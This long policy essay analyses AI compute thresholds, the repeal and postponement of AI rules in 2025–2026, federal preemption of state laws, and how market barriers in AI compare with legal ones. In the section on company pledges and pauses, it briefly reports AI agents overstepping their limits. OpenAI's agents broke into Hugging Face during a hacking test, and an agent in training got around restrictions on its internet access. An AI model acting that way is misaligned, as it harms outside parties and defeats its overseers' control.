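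The agency had to set the thresholds to target models that posed a significant risk of critical harm, so it could have raised them if large models turned out to be safe. This is closer to a test for when restrictions should lapse than anything in the EU act. But a model was covered only if it also cost more than $100 million to train, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that the agency couldn't change this figure. thezvi noted in *Guide to SB 1047* that the compute threshold could therefore exempt a model that met the cost test but could not bring in one that didn't.

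Suppose a dollar bought 10^18 FLOP when the bill took effect, so a model trained with 10^26 FLOP cost exactly $100 million. If the price of computing then halved, the same model would cost $50 million and fall outside the law. The agency could not bring it back by lowering the compute threshold, however far. The law would have loosened as computing got cheaper, even if the danger had grown.

**SB 53**, the law that California did pass, has a weaker mechanism. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the act covers. The department can advise loosening or tightening the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. Orrick warns that there is "no guarantee" the thresholds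 will keep up with training techniques.

The department's instructions, much like the EU's, also tie its advice to the frontier. The department must consider how to keep the definition focused on models at the frontier of AI development, but the instructions don't directly require it to consider whether those models are still dangerous. The legislature's findings do anticipate one change, that smaller companies may someday pose catastrophic risks and require additional legislation.

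SB 53 also lets the state's emergency office accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own, which can spare companies duplicate paperwork. The federal rules must be substantially equivalent or stricter, and the office must withdraw its acceptance if they no longer are. The only part of the act with a built-in end is a planning group for a public computing cluster, which dissolves after delivering its report.

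The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate that September, would create a federal testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Developers who deployed a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

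The programme would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. However, the duty to participate and the ban on deployment are in a separate section, which the bill doesn't expressly repeal when the programme ends. A court would probably conclude that nobody can be required to join a programme that no longer exists. A careful drafter would still end the duties and the programme on the same date.

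Within 360 days, the energy secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing, and update it every year. Gersen might approve of gathering evidence before passing a permanent law, but supporters could also use seven annual plans for permanent oversight to argue for renewal. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) predicts that the programme would be "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort". That is a guess about politics, though under the bill the programme is plainly a step towards something longer-lasting.

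The secretary could propose a new definition of the covered models, with a higher or lower threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution and either the president signed the resolution or Congress overrode a veto. That is nearly as hard as amending the statute. Congress can't copy the EU's arrangement, in which either the Parliament or the Council may block a change, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber may not veto an agency's decision.

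### Letting an agency decide

Arnold and Bernardo, of the Institute for Law & AI, call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". They acknowledge three objections to letting an agency do it. Companies may be unable to plan if the rules keep changing, the agency may lack the expertise, and it may apply the law far beyond what legislators intended. For example, it might apply a law about extreme risks to ordinary chatbots.

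They propose limiting the agency's choices in advance. A statute can specify what evidence the agency must consider, when it reviews the threshold and how much notice it gives. It can also include a purpose clause that limits future updates. One of their sample clauses would confine coverage to models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that "materially and substantially increase the risk" of a named harm. Because either condition is enough, the most advanced models would stay eligible for coverage even if they no longer increased any risk. Requiring both conditions would end coverage for those models.

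Agency overreach is a reasonable worry, given how the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its chip controls to remote computing. Courts offer some protection because, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. But a court might also strike down an agency's decision to raise or abolish a threshold if Congress didn't clearly authorise it.

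An agency may also leave a rule alone for decades, as the Federal Aviation Administration did with its supersonic ban. Fixed review dates may help. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. The survey found that agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so. All the surveyed agencies reported that reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time. However, they were assessing their own work, and an improved rule may be a stricter one.

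A legislature could let the agency raise a compute threshold on its own but require a new statute to lower it, which would address the fear of overreach. However, algorithmic progress can make a threshold too high within two or three years, before the legislature has acted to lower it.

A law could also loosen the threshold by default, for example by doubling it every year unless the agency published evidence that the newly released models were dangerous. Drafters would need to choose the rate carefully. If training also became three times as efficient each year, doubling the threshold would let developers use six times as much effective compute as the year before without approval.

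## How AI rules were repealed, postponed or overridden in 2025 and 2026

Governments have already weakened several AI rules without using sunset clauses, scheduled reviews or adjustable thresholds. They revoked one on a president's first day in office, stopped enforcing another, and postponed or rewrote others before companies had to obey them.

These cases are the only direct evidence of how AI rules end. The people who weakened the rules mostly argued that a rule cost too much, helped foreign competitors or belonged at a different level of government, and rarely claimed that the danger had passed.

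### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Relying on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, he told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe how they protected the model against theft and share the results of their safety tests, but the order didn't stop anyone from training a model.

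President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office and less than 15 months after Biden had signed it. He cancelled dozens of Biden's other orders at the same time and didn't have to publish evidence or consult anyone. In another order three days later, he described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation and told officials to look for measures taken under Biden's AI order that they could suspend or rescind.

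In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed one such measure, a rule that would have required quarterly reports from the same developers, but did not finish it in time. If it had, Trump's officials would have had to repeal the rule separately or leave it unenforced.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Officials chose not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week. The rule would have required companies to get licences to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. It would also have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

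On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department said it would drop the rule, which it claimed "would have stifled American innovation". Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported this as a repeal, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS removed most of it on 19 November 2026, in a new rule that also restricted remote access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

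Non-enforcement is quicker than repeal because officials only have to announce it. But the rule is still law, and a later official could enforce it. Morrison Foerster also notes that it was unclear which parts of the Diffusion Rule remained valid, since some restated older guidance.

Companies take a risk when they treat a lack of enforcement as permission. Many firms believed they could legally rent computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. BIS now claims that a 2023 rule already covered some of these arrangements. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) ridicules that claim as retroactive. WilmerHale reports that BIS wants companies that broke the 2023 rule to turn themselves in.

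The replacement is stricter than the Diffusion Rule in some ways. According to WilmerHale, the old rule would have let a company export more than twice as much computing power without a licence as the new threshold for remote access allows. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required permits for AI chip exports worldwide (Eastland, 2026, *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits for global AI chip*). Eight months later BIS introduced a narrower worldwide requirement, for chips going to data centres that serve Chinese companies, and new licence requirements for chips sent to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil.

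The control on model weights ended, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The worry that China would gain access to American computing power persisted, and the government kept changing its mind about how much trade to give up to prevent that.

### Chip sales to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its policy on direct sales of advanced AI chips to China in January 2026. It had previously reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", which meant that it would normally refuse them. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The change took effect on the day of publication, as export rules can.

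Under the new policy, a seller's total shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of what it ships to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. The seller must also certify that the exports won't delay American orders.

BIS argued that the change would secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. This is the closest any of these governments came to claiming that a restriction no longer served its purpose. By then the H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips, much as the computers that officials freed from export licences in the 1990s had become ordinary. However, BIS didn't claim that the chips would be harmless if the Chinese military used them, and it kept the presumption of denial for faster chips.

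By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, more than a thousand times the roughly 750 at which the November rule starts to require a licence for remote access. The department was therefore loosening controls on chip sales in the same year that it tightened them on remote access. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said that it had halted H200 shipments to China, according to Lau and colleagues.

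Congress may now write limits on chip sales into statute. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that in early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip-control bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a lobbying campaign with White House support that got a similar measure removed from the defence bill. Supporters of the restriction tried again, and allegations that a large Nvidia customer had helped supply restricted chips to China strengthened their case.

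Eastland says the AI OVERWATCH Act's main ban would block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues call the ban permanent. If it is permanent, a future Congress would have to repeal it to allow sales, even if the chips had become as common as office computers.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It required companies to assess these systems' risks and run programmes to manage them. It didn't limit how anyone trained a model, so it is only loosely comparable to a compute cap or a developer licence.

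Colorado's AI act never took effect in its original form. Governor Jared Polis and the AI industry complained soon after it passed that it went too far, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado's Repeal And Replacement Of Its Landmark AI*. Legislators tried to amend it in 2025, couldn't agree, and moved the start date from February to June 2026 instead. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed a replacement that takes effect in January 2027.

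The new law drops the required risk assessments and management programmes. A company must still tell people when an automated system will influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain it within 30 days, and the person can ask for a human to review it. The law is also broader in places, as it removes an exemption for small businesses and a legal defence for companies that followed recognised risk standards (National Law Review, *Colorado's SB 26-189*, 2026). Each violation can cost up to $20,000.

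Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* attributes the rewrite to worries about overregulation, which the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws reflected. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, said he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). He still wanted to prevent discrimination by AI but had settled for a less restrictive way to do it.

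Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original act, but Colorado replaced it before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have hurried the legislators, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the legislature had already postponed the act in 2025.

### The EU's postponed duties

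The EU's AI Act was due to impose duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026, and similar duties on AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying both sets of duties in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It argued that the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready, and it wanted to reduce the cost of compliance.

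The European Parliament and the member governments reached a political agreement in May 2026, and the postponement entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first duties were to begin. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The same law also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

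The process took about eight months, which shows that even a statute whose changes several parties can veto can change quickly if they all want the change. They kept the duties on the largest general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

A postponement is weaker than a repeal because the duties will still begin unless legislators act again. Colorado's legislators replaced their law nine months after postponing it, and the EU could do the same before December 2027.

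### How preemption works

Congress can preempt a state law by saying so in a federal statute. A court can also find a state law preempted because a company couldn't obey both it and federal law, or because it obstructs the federal law.

Suppose Congress required AI developers to report safety incidents within ten days. New York will require reports within 72 hours, and California usually allows 15 days. If the federal law displaced all state rules on the subject, ten days would replace both limits. If it set only a minimum standard, New York could keep its shorter deadline, but ten days would replace California's limit. A minimum standard is harder to apply to a state law that is stricter in one respect and looser in another, such as one that requires audits but gives developers longer to report.

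A state law that is preempted rather than repealed stays in the state's code and may become enforceable again if the federal obstacle disappears. In 1890 the Supreme Court held that states couldn't ban the sale of imported liquor in its original packaging, because such bans interfered with trade between states. Congress then passed a law permitting them, and in *In re Rahrer* (1891) the Court let Kansas apply its existing ban without passing it again. If Congress preempted state AI laws for a fixed period, they might likewise come back into force when that period ended, whether or not they were still needed.

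### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill included no federal safety rules to replace them. The Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority only if the bill's provisions concern the budget, so senators made the ban a condition for states to receive federal broadband money. An attempt to shorten the ban to five years failed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

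The president then sought a similar result without Congress. In the December 2025 order that threatened states' broadband money, he also told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The task force can ask a court to strike down a law, but Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has argued that the president can't strike one down himself.

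In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement claiming that federal regulation can override laws like Colorado's original act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. By late November, neither the task force nor the commission's theory had led to a court ruling.

Political pressure worked faster in Utah. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force, but the administration had influence over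 its own party's legislators that it lacked over Democrats in California. Fiefia won a state Senate seat that year and plans to propose the bill again.

### Preemption in Congress now

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The following month they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

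The November elections changed its prospects by giving Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. Trahan has since outlined a version that would set a federal minimum and let states keep more protective laws. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The president could still veto any bill.

The argument for preemption is mostly about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in 2025, using its own assumptions, that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that CCIA's head, Matt Schruers,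 also argues that differing state rules are especially expensive for small firms.

This argument applies equally to state laws that are still needed and those that aren't. If Congress accepted it, preemption could remove an obsolete law, but only by accident. The opposing argument, that states must be able to respond to new risks, also applies to both kinds of law. Fiefia told the same panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI", which is an equally good reason to let states adopt new rules and to make them review old ones.

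### Company pledges and pauses

AI companies can lift restrictions they set for themselves without persuading anyone else. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped the promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy. The danger hadn't passed, but pausing alone had become less attractive. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

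Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless paused some of their work later that year. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

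OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The pause covered other training and testing that involved tool use by the company's most capable models. OpenAI set no date for resuming and said it would do so only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). The company also shelved the public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it had planned for October.

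The September pause is unusual among these cases because the condition for ending it concerns safety. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the condition, and the company loses money and time while it waits. A regulator would have less reason to end a pause too early, though if it feared blame for an accident, it would have more reason to let the pause run too long.

### Rules that had not yet started

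The table compares how old each restraint was when somebody weakened it.

| Restraint | Who weakened it | Age at the time | Had it taken effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | The president | Under 15 months | Yes |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Commerce Department | 4 months when officials dropped it, 22 when they removed it | Mostly not |
| Limits on chip sales to China | BIS | Just over 3 years | Yes |
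| Colorado's AI Act | Legislature and governor | 15 months when postponed, 24 when replaced | No |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Parliament and member governments, on the Commission's proposal | About 25 months | No |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | The company | About 29 months | Yes |

The executive branch weakened restraints both before and after they took effect, and Anthropic dropped a pledge that was already in force. The two legislatures changed only duties that hadn't taken effect yet, each shortly before a deadline.

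One reason may be that companies save more if a law ends before they have to comply. Suppose compliance costs a company $5 million to set up and $1 million a year to maintain. At the 10% rate used earlier, the yearly costs have a present value of $10 million, so ending the law saves the company $15 million before it pays for setup and $10 million afterwards. A company that has already paid may also want its rivals to bear the same cost. Before the law takes effect, no auditors or compliance firms depend on it for income.

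A start date, like an expiry date, also forces legislators to decide. If they do nothing, companies start to incur costs on a known day and will blame them. Once the law is in force, legislators have no such deadline and can put off the decision indefinitely.

These cases therefore provide little evidence about statutes that have been in force for decades. The oldest restraint in the table was just over three years old, and BIS could change it without a vote in Congress. I also expect the table to make AI rules look more fragile than they are, because it includes only those that somebody weakened. CCIA counted 131 AI bills that states enacted in 2025 alone, and a fair estimate of the repeal rate would require tracking all of them.

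The laws on advanced models that have taken effect were still in force in December 2026, but they are too new for this to be strong evidence that such laws last. The EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied for 16 months and California's SB 53 for 11. Even if each had a 20% chance of repeal every year, there would be about a 60% chance that both were still in force.

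## Market barriers in AI, and how fast they erode beside legal ones

No AI law now in force stops a new company from training a model. Most companies stay out because they lack the money, chips, engineers or customers. If these market barriers would protect incumbents' lead for only months, a licensing requirement that kept rivals out could protect it for much longer.

### Bain's and Stigler's definitions

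Economists have argued since the 1950s about what counts as a barrier to entry. In 1956, Joe Bain defined it as an advantage that lets established sellers "persistently raise their prices above competitive levels" without attracting new firms (quoted in McAfee and Mialon, 2004, *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*). George Stigler later defined it as a cost that firms must bear to enter an industry but that firms already in it don't bear.

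Suppose a competitive AI model costs $1 billion to train. The incumbent paid that too, so Stigler would find no barrier. Bain would find one if the expense let the incumbent keep its prices well above its average costs without attracting a rival. If the incumbent had trained its model for only $100 million, Stigler would find a barrier as well, equal to the $900 million difference.

A model in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 2004) shows why the choice of definition matters. Suppose a company with no rivals would earn $8 billion from its AI model, before training costs. Each new competitor takes customers and pushes prices down. Under Schmalensee's assumptions, each of *n* companies earns 4/(*n* + 1)² of what a monopolist would, also before training costs.

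| Companies in the market | Earnings of each before training costs | Price compared with a monopolist's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 billion | 100% |
| 2 | $3.6 billion | 67% |
| 3 | $2 billion | 50% |
| 4 | $1.3 billion | 40% |
| 5 | $0.9 billion | 33% |

If training costs $1 billion, a fourth company can enter at a profit but a fifth can't. If it costs $4 billion, even a second company would lose money. The incumbent can't recover its own training costs by leaving the market, so those costs don't affect how many rivals enter. Schmalensee prefers Bain's approach for competition cases because Stigler's definition would find no barrier in a market that high training costs had left to a single company.

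McAfee and Mialon add that a cost can matter because it delays entry, even if incumbents once paid it too. They call such a cost an "antitrust" barrier and reserve "economic" barrier for Stigler's kind. The antitrust definition suits AI because rivals usually arrive, and the main uncertainty is when.

The definitions also differ on licences. Stigler would call a licence a barrier if it exempted existing developers, but not if it cost every developer the same. Bain would call either kind a barrier if it let incumbents keep prices high.

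### What a new AI company needs

OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023, and some observers think its successor cost about $1 billion. Investors have been willing to pay such sums. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, point out that Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017, when it had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. But much of their money came from established technology companies. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, listed five prominent AI start-ups that each had at least one such investor.

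The cost of training depends heavily on whether a company wants to match an old model or build the best new one. Goldstein and Salib cite Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed capability halves about every eight months, while the cost of the largest training runs doubles about every eight months. The table shows how training costs would change, starting from a $1 billion model, if both trends continued, which is far from certain.

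| Years from now | Cost of matching today's model | Cost of a new frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 2 | $125 million | $8 billion |
| 4 | $16 million | $64 billion |

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and was much better. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the reported cost covers only the final training run, not the research that made it so cheap, but they argue that others can now copy the method without repeating that research.

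The price of using a model has also fallen. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 at $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text). That August, it charged $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. Goldstein and Salib count this as an eightfold reduction, though the price of output tokens fell only fourfold, from $40 to $10. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test.

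Chips are a much more durable barrier. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) reports estimates that Nvidia had 80% to 95% of the market for AI graphics chips. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, made the machines needed to print the smallest circuits. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing, which most developers rent because they can't afford their own data centres. These figures date from 2021 to 2023. Google now sells access to its own AI chips, and AMD and Intel are trying to catch up with Nvidia. But Goldstein and Salib still describe chips and cloud computing as considerably more concentrated than AI models.

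Electricity is partly a legal barrier, because a large data centre may need planning permission, a grid connection and pollution permits. In 2024 xAI equipped a data centre in Memphis in about four months, partly by running gas turbines on the site. Environmental groups then accused the company of operating the turbines without the necessary permits.

Narechania and Sitaraman worry that data will protect incumbents. The most popular product collects the most data from its users, and its owner uses that data to improve the product, which attracts more users. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a paper from the free-market Mercatus Center, disputes this, arguing that data is an ordinary business expense because a newcomer can buy it, license it or gather it from the web. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models better than GPT-4, although OpenAI had started with far more users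 than nearly all of them.

User data also matters less than it did. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Goldstein and Salib argue that this depends more on well-designed problems than on records of conversations. They accept that user data could become important again for practical work, for instance if a model learned an electrician's job by directing a person over video.

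Copyright could create a data barrier that meets even Stigler's narrow definition, under which entrants must bear a cost that incumbents did not. The first developers trained on a great deal of text without paying for it, but websites such as Reddit now charge for access, and authors and publishers have sued several developers. Latecomers may therefore have to pay for material that incumbents used for free.

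Skilled AI researchers are scarce, but they can leave one company to join or start another. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and former Google and Meta researchers founded the French developer Mistral two years later. Since 1872, California has refused to enforce most agreements not to join a competitor, which helps explain why know-how spreads so quickly there. A newcomer still has to outbid some of the richest companies in the world to hire researchers.

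Distribution may be the hardest advantage to copy, after chips. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, and Google can put its models in front of everyone who uses its search engine or phones. People can try another chatbot in a minute, and some pay for two because one writes better code, but a company that has built a model into its software and trained its staff to use it has more reason to keep it.

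### How long a lead in AI lasts

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps its trained weights private. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones is therefore a convenient measure of how quickly a technical lead disappears.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, based on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. It had earlier estimated three months. The lag was longer in 2023 and 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found, using a different test, that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4.

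Some delays are longer than the average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability and about seven months on a test of understanding furniture assembly. Developers may also tune their models to do well on published tests. *How far behind are open models* reports that private tests suggest the gap is almost twice what public tests show, or about eight months instead of four. The article also cautions that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, so some of the difference may come from how people ran the tests.

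The best closed model can also improve during a four-month lag, so an open model that matches an older closed model may still trail the current leader. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Users could now get the older capability from an open model but still had to buy a closed one to get the best available.

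The leading AI model also changes often. GPT-4 held first place on Epoch's index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus replaced it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

These changes are weaker evidence of open entry than they may seem. Goldstein and Salib name only four companies with a plausible claim to the best model in the previous two or three years: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. These companies may compete fiercely and constantly overtake one another even if a fifth can't afford to join them.

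### The dispute over natural monopoly

A market is a natural monopoly if one company can serve all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Vipra and Korinek argued that the market for the most capable AI models tends towards natural monopoly, because training a model is expensive but answering each extra question is cheap. They expected intense competition among less advanced models. Narechania and Sitaraman argued more broadly that a few companies would dominate several layers of the industry, from chips to models.

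Goldstein and Salib answer that the important measure is the cost of training relative to the size of the market. By their figures, a model such as GPT-5 costs roughly $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run, and brings in over $10 billion in revenue. A single company would spend $6 billion to serve these customers. Two companies sharing them would spend $7 billion between them, because each would train its own model. The duplication adds only 17% to the cost, and the lower prices and better products that come from competition could easily outweigh that.

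If training cost $10 billion and nothing else changed, the duplication would add 67%. If the cost of a frontier run doubles every eight months, it nearly triples each year, so the market has to grow almost as fast to keep the ratio down. Goldstein and Salib also count only a single training run as the fixed cost. They acknowledge that frontier developers lose a lot of money overall and attribute this mainly to spending on research and growth. But a company trying to reach the frontier has to pay for research too, so their ratio makes entry look easier than it is.

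Their second argument is that a follower can come close to the leader's performance with much less computation, because performance improves slowly as developers add more. In an influential OpenAI study from 2020, ten times as much computation reduced a model's prediction error by only about 11%. But a small difference in prediction error can mean a large difference in what a model can do, and some customers will pay a lot for the model that finds a software flaw the others miss.

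Narechania and Sitaraman doubted that open models would solve the problem. Open-weight developers still need chips and cloud computing, and an open model may come with conditions. The licence for Llama 3.1 required Meta's approval for any product with more than 700 million users. They also observed that the free operating system Linux never seriously threatened Windows on desktop computers. But Linux runs most of the world's web servers, so the comparison supports both sides.

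Both earlier papers appeared before DeepSeek's V3 and before reinforcement learning became so important. Evidence since then has gone against the fear that leading models would pull steadily further ahead, but it has done much less to weaken the concern about chips and cloud computing. Vipra and Korinek's distinction between the frontier and the models behind it has held up well, since many companies can now match an old capability but only a few can afford to compete for the lead.

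### How long high profits last elsewhere

Economists have measured how quickly unusually high profits disappear across the whole economy. In *Forecasting Profitability and Earnings* (2000), Eugene Fama and Kenneth French studied thousands of American companies and found that the gap between a company's profitability and its expected level closed by about 38% a year. At that rate, less than a tenth of the gap remains after five years.

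But profits tend to return to a higher level at some companies than at others. Dennis Mueller followed nearly 600 large American manufacturers from 1950 to 1972 for his book *Profits in the Long Run* (1986). Companies that were unusually profitable at the start still tended to be more profitable than average at the end. Competition seems to remove most temporary advantages within a few years but leave some companies with an edge for decades.

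Comparing the 38% with the rate at which American states abolish occupational licences, about 0.1% a year, would greatly exaggerate how much faster market barriers erode than legal ones. A company's profits shrink gradually, and much of the change is good or bad luck wearing off, whereas a licence counts as surviving until the state abolishes it completely. The profit studies also don't separate companies protected by law from those that had only market advantages.

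### Whether legal barriers last longer

A rival can erode a market barrier by designing a cheaper product, without anyone's permission. A legal barrier lasts until someone with authority repeals it, relaxes it or stops enforcing it, unless people evade it or some change makes it irrelevant. This is a good reason to expect legal barriers to last longer, and American railways fit that expectation. Railways had large cost advantages in the late 1800s, which trucks eroded from the 1920s, but regulation "often fails to 'disappear' when the natural monopoly does," according to the textbook *Economics of Regulation*, in a passage quoted by Goldstein and Salib. Congress responded to the trucks in 1935 by regulating them too, and it did not substantially deregulate either industry until 1980.

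In American aluminium, by contrast, the market barrier outlasted the legal one by about three decades. The company now called Alcoa relied on patents until the last important one expired in 1909, but it remained the country's only producer of new aluminium until about 1940, helped by its size, its access to cheap electricity and a tariff on imports. Its monopoly ended partly because the government built aluminium plants during the Second World War and then sold them to two competitors.

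Google's search engine is a more recent example of a long-lived market lead. In 2024, a federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and found that its share of American searches had grown from about 80% in 2009 to about 90% in 2020. Google paid more than $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. An AI developer with a similar hold on distribution might stay dominant even if its rivals' models were just as good.

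A legal barrier can also lose most of its value while the law stays in force. New York City limited the number of yellow taxis by requiring each to have a medallion, and medallions sold for over $1 million in 2014. Uber and similar companies operated under a separate, existing licence for cars booked in advance. By 2018 some medallions were selling for less than $200,000, although only yellow taxis could still pick up street hails in most of Manhattan. That year the city also limited the number of app-based cars.

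Patents are probably the best evidence that the state can create a barrier and reliably end it. An American patent normally expires 20 years after the date of application, without a vote in Congress, and then anyone may use the invention. However, owners often extend their protection. The main patent on Humira, a very profitable arthritis drug, expired in 2016, but its maker had obtained many others and reached settlements with its competitors, and the first American copy did not go on sale until 2023.

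Legal barriers therefore don't always outlast market ones, because both the design of the law and the type of market advantage matter. In AI, a law that protects a technical lead is likely to last much longer than the lead would have on its own, since rivals have recently been closing such leads in months. The gap may be small for advantages in chips or distribution, which could last for decades without legal protection.

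### How a licence could preserve a lead

Suppose the leading AI developer earns an extra $100 million a month until a rival matches its model. If that takes four months, the lead is worth $400 million. Now suppose a new law requires a six-month safety review before anyone releases a model. Both companies wait six months, so the lead still lasts four months and is still worth $400 million.

If the newcomer must spend another year obtaining a developer licence, which the incumbent already has, the lead lasts 16 months and is worth $1.6 billion. If the regulator issues only a fixed number of licences, the lead could last as long as the law does, even if the incumbent does nothing to deserve it.

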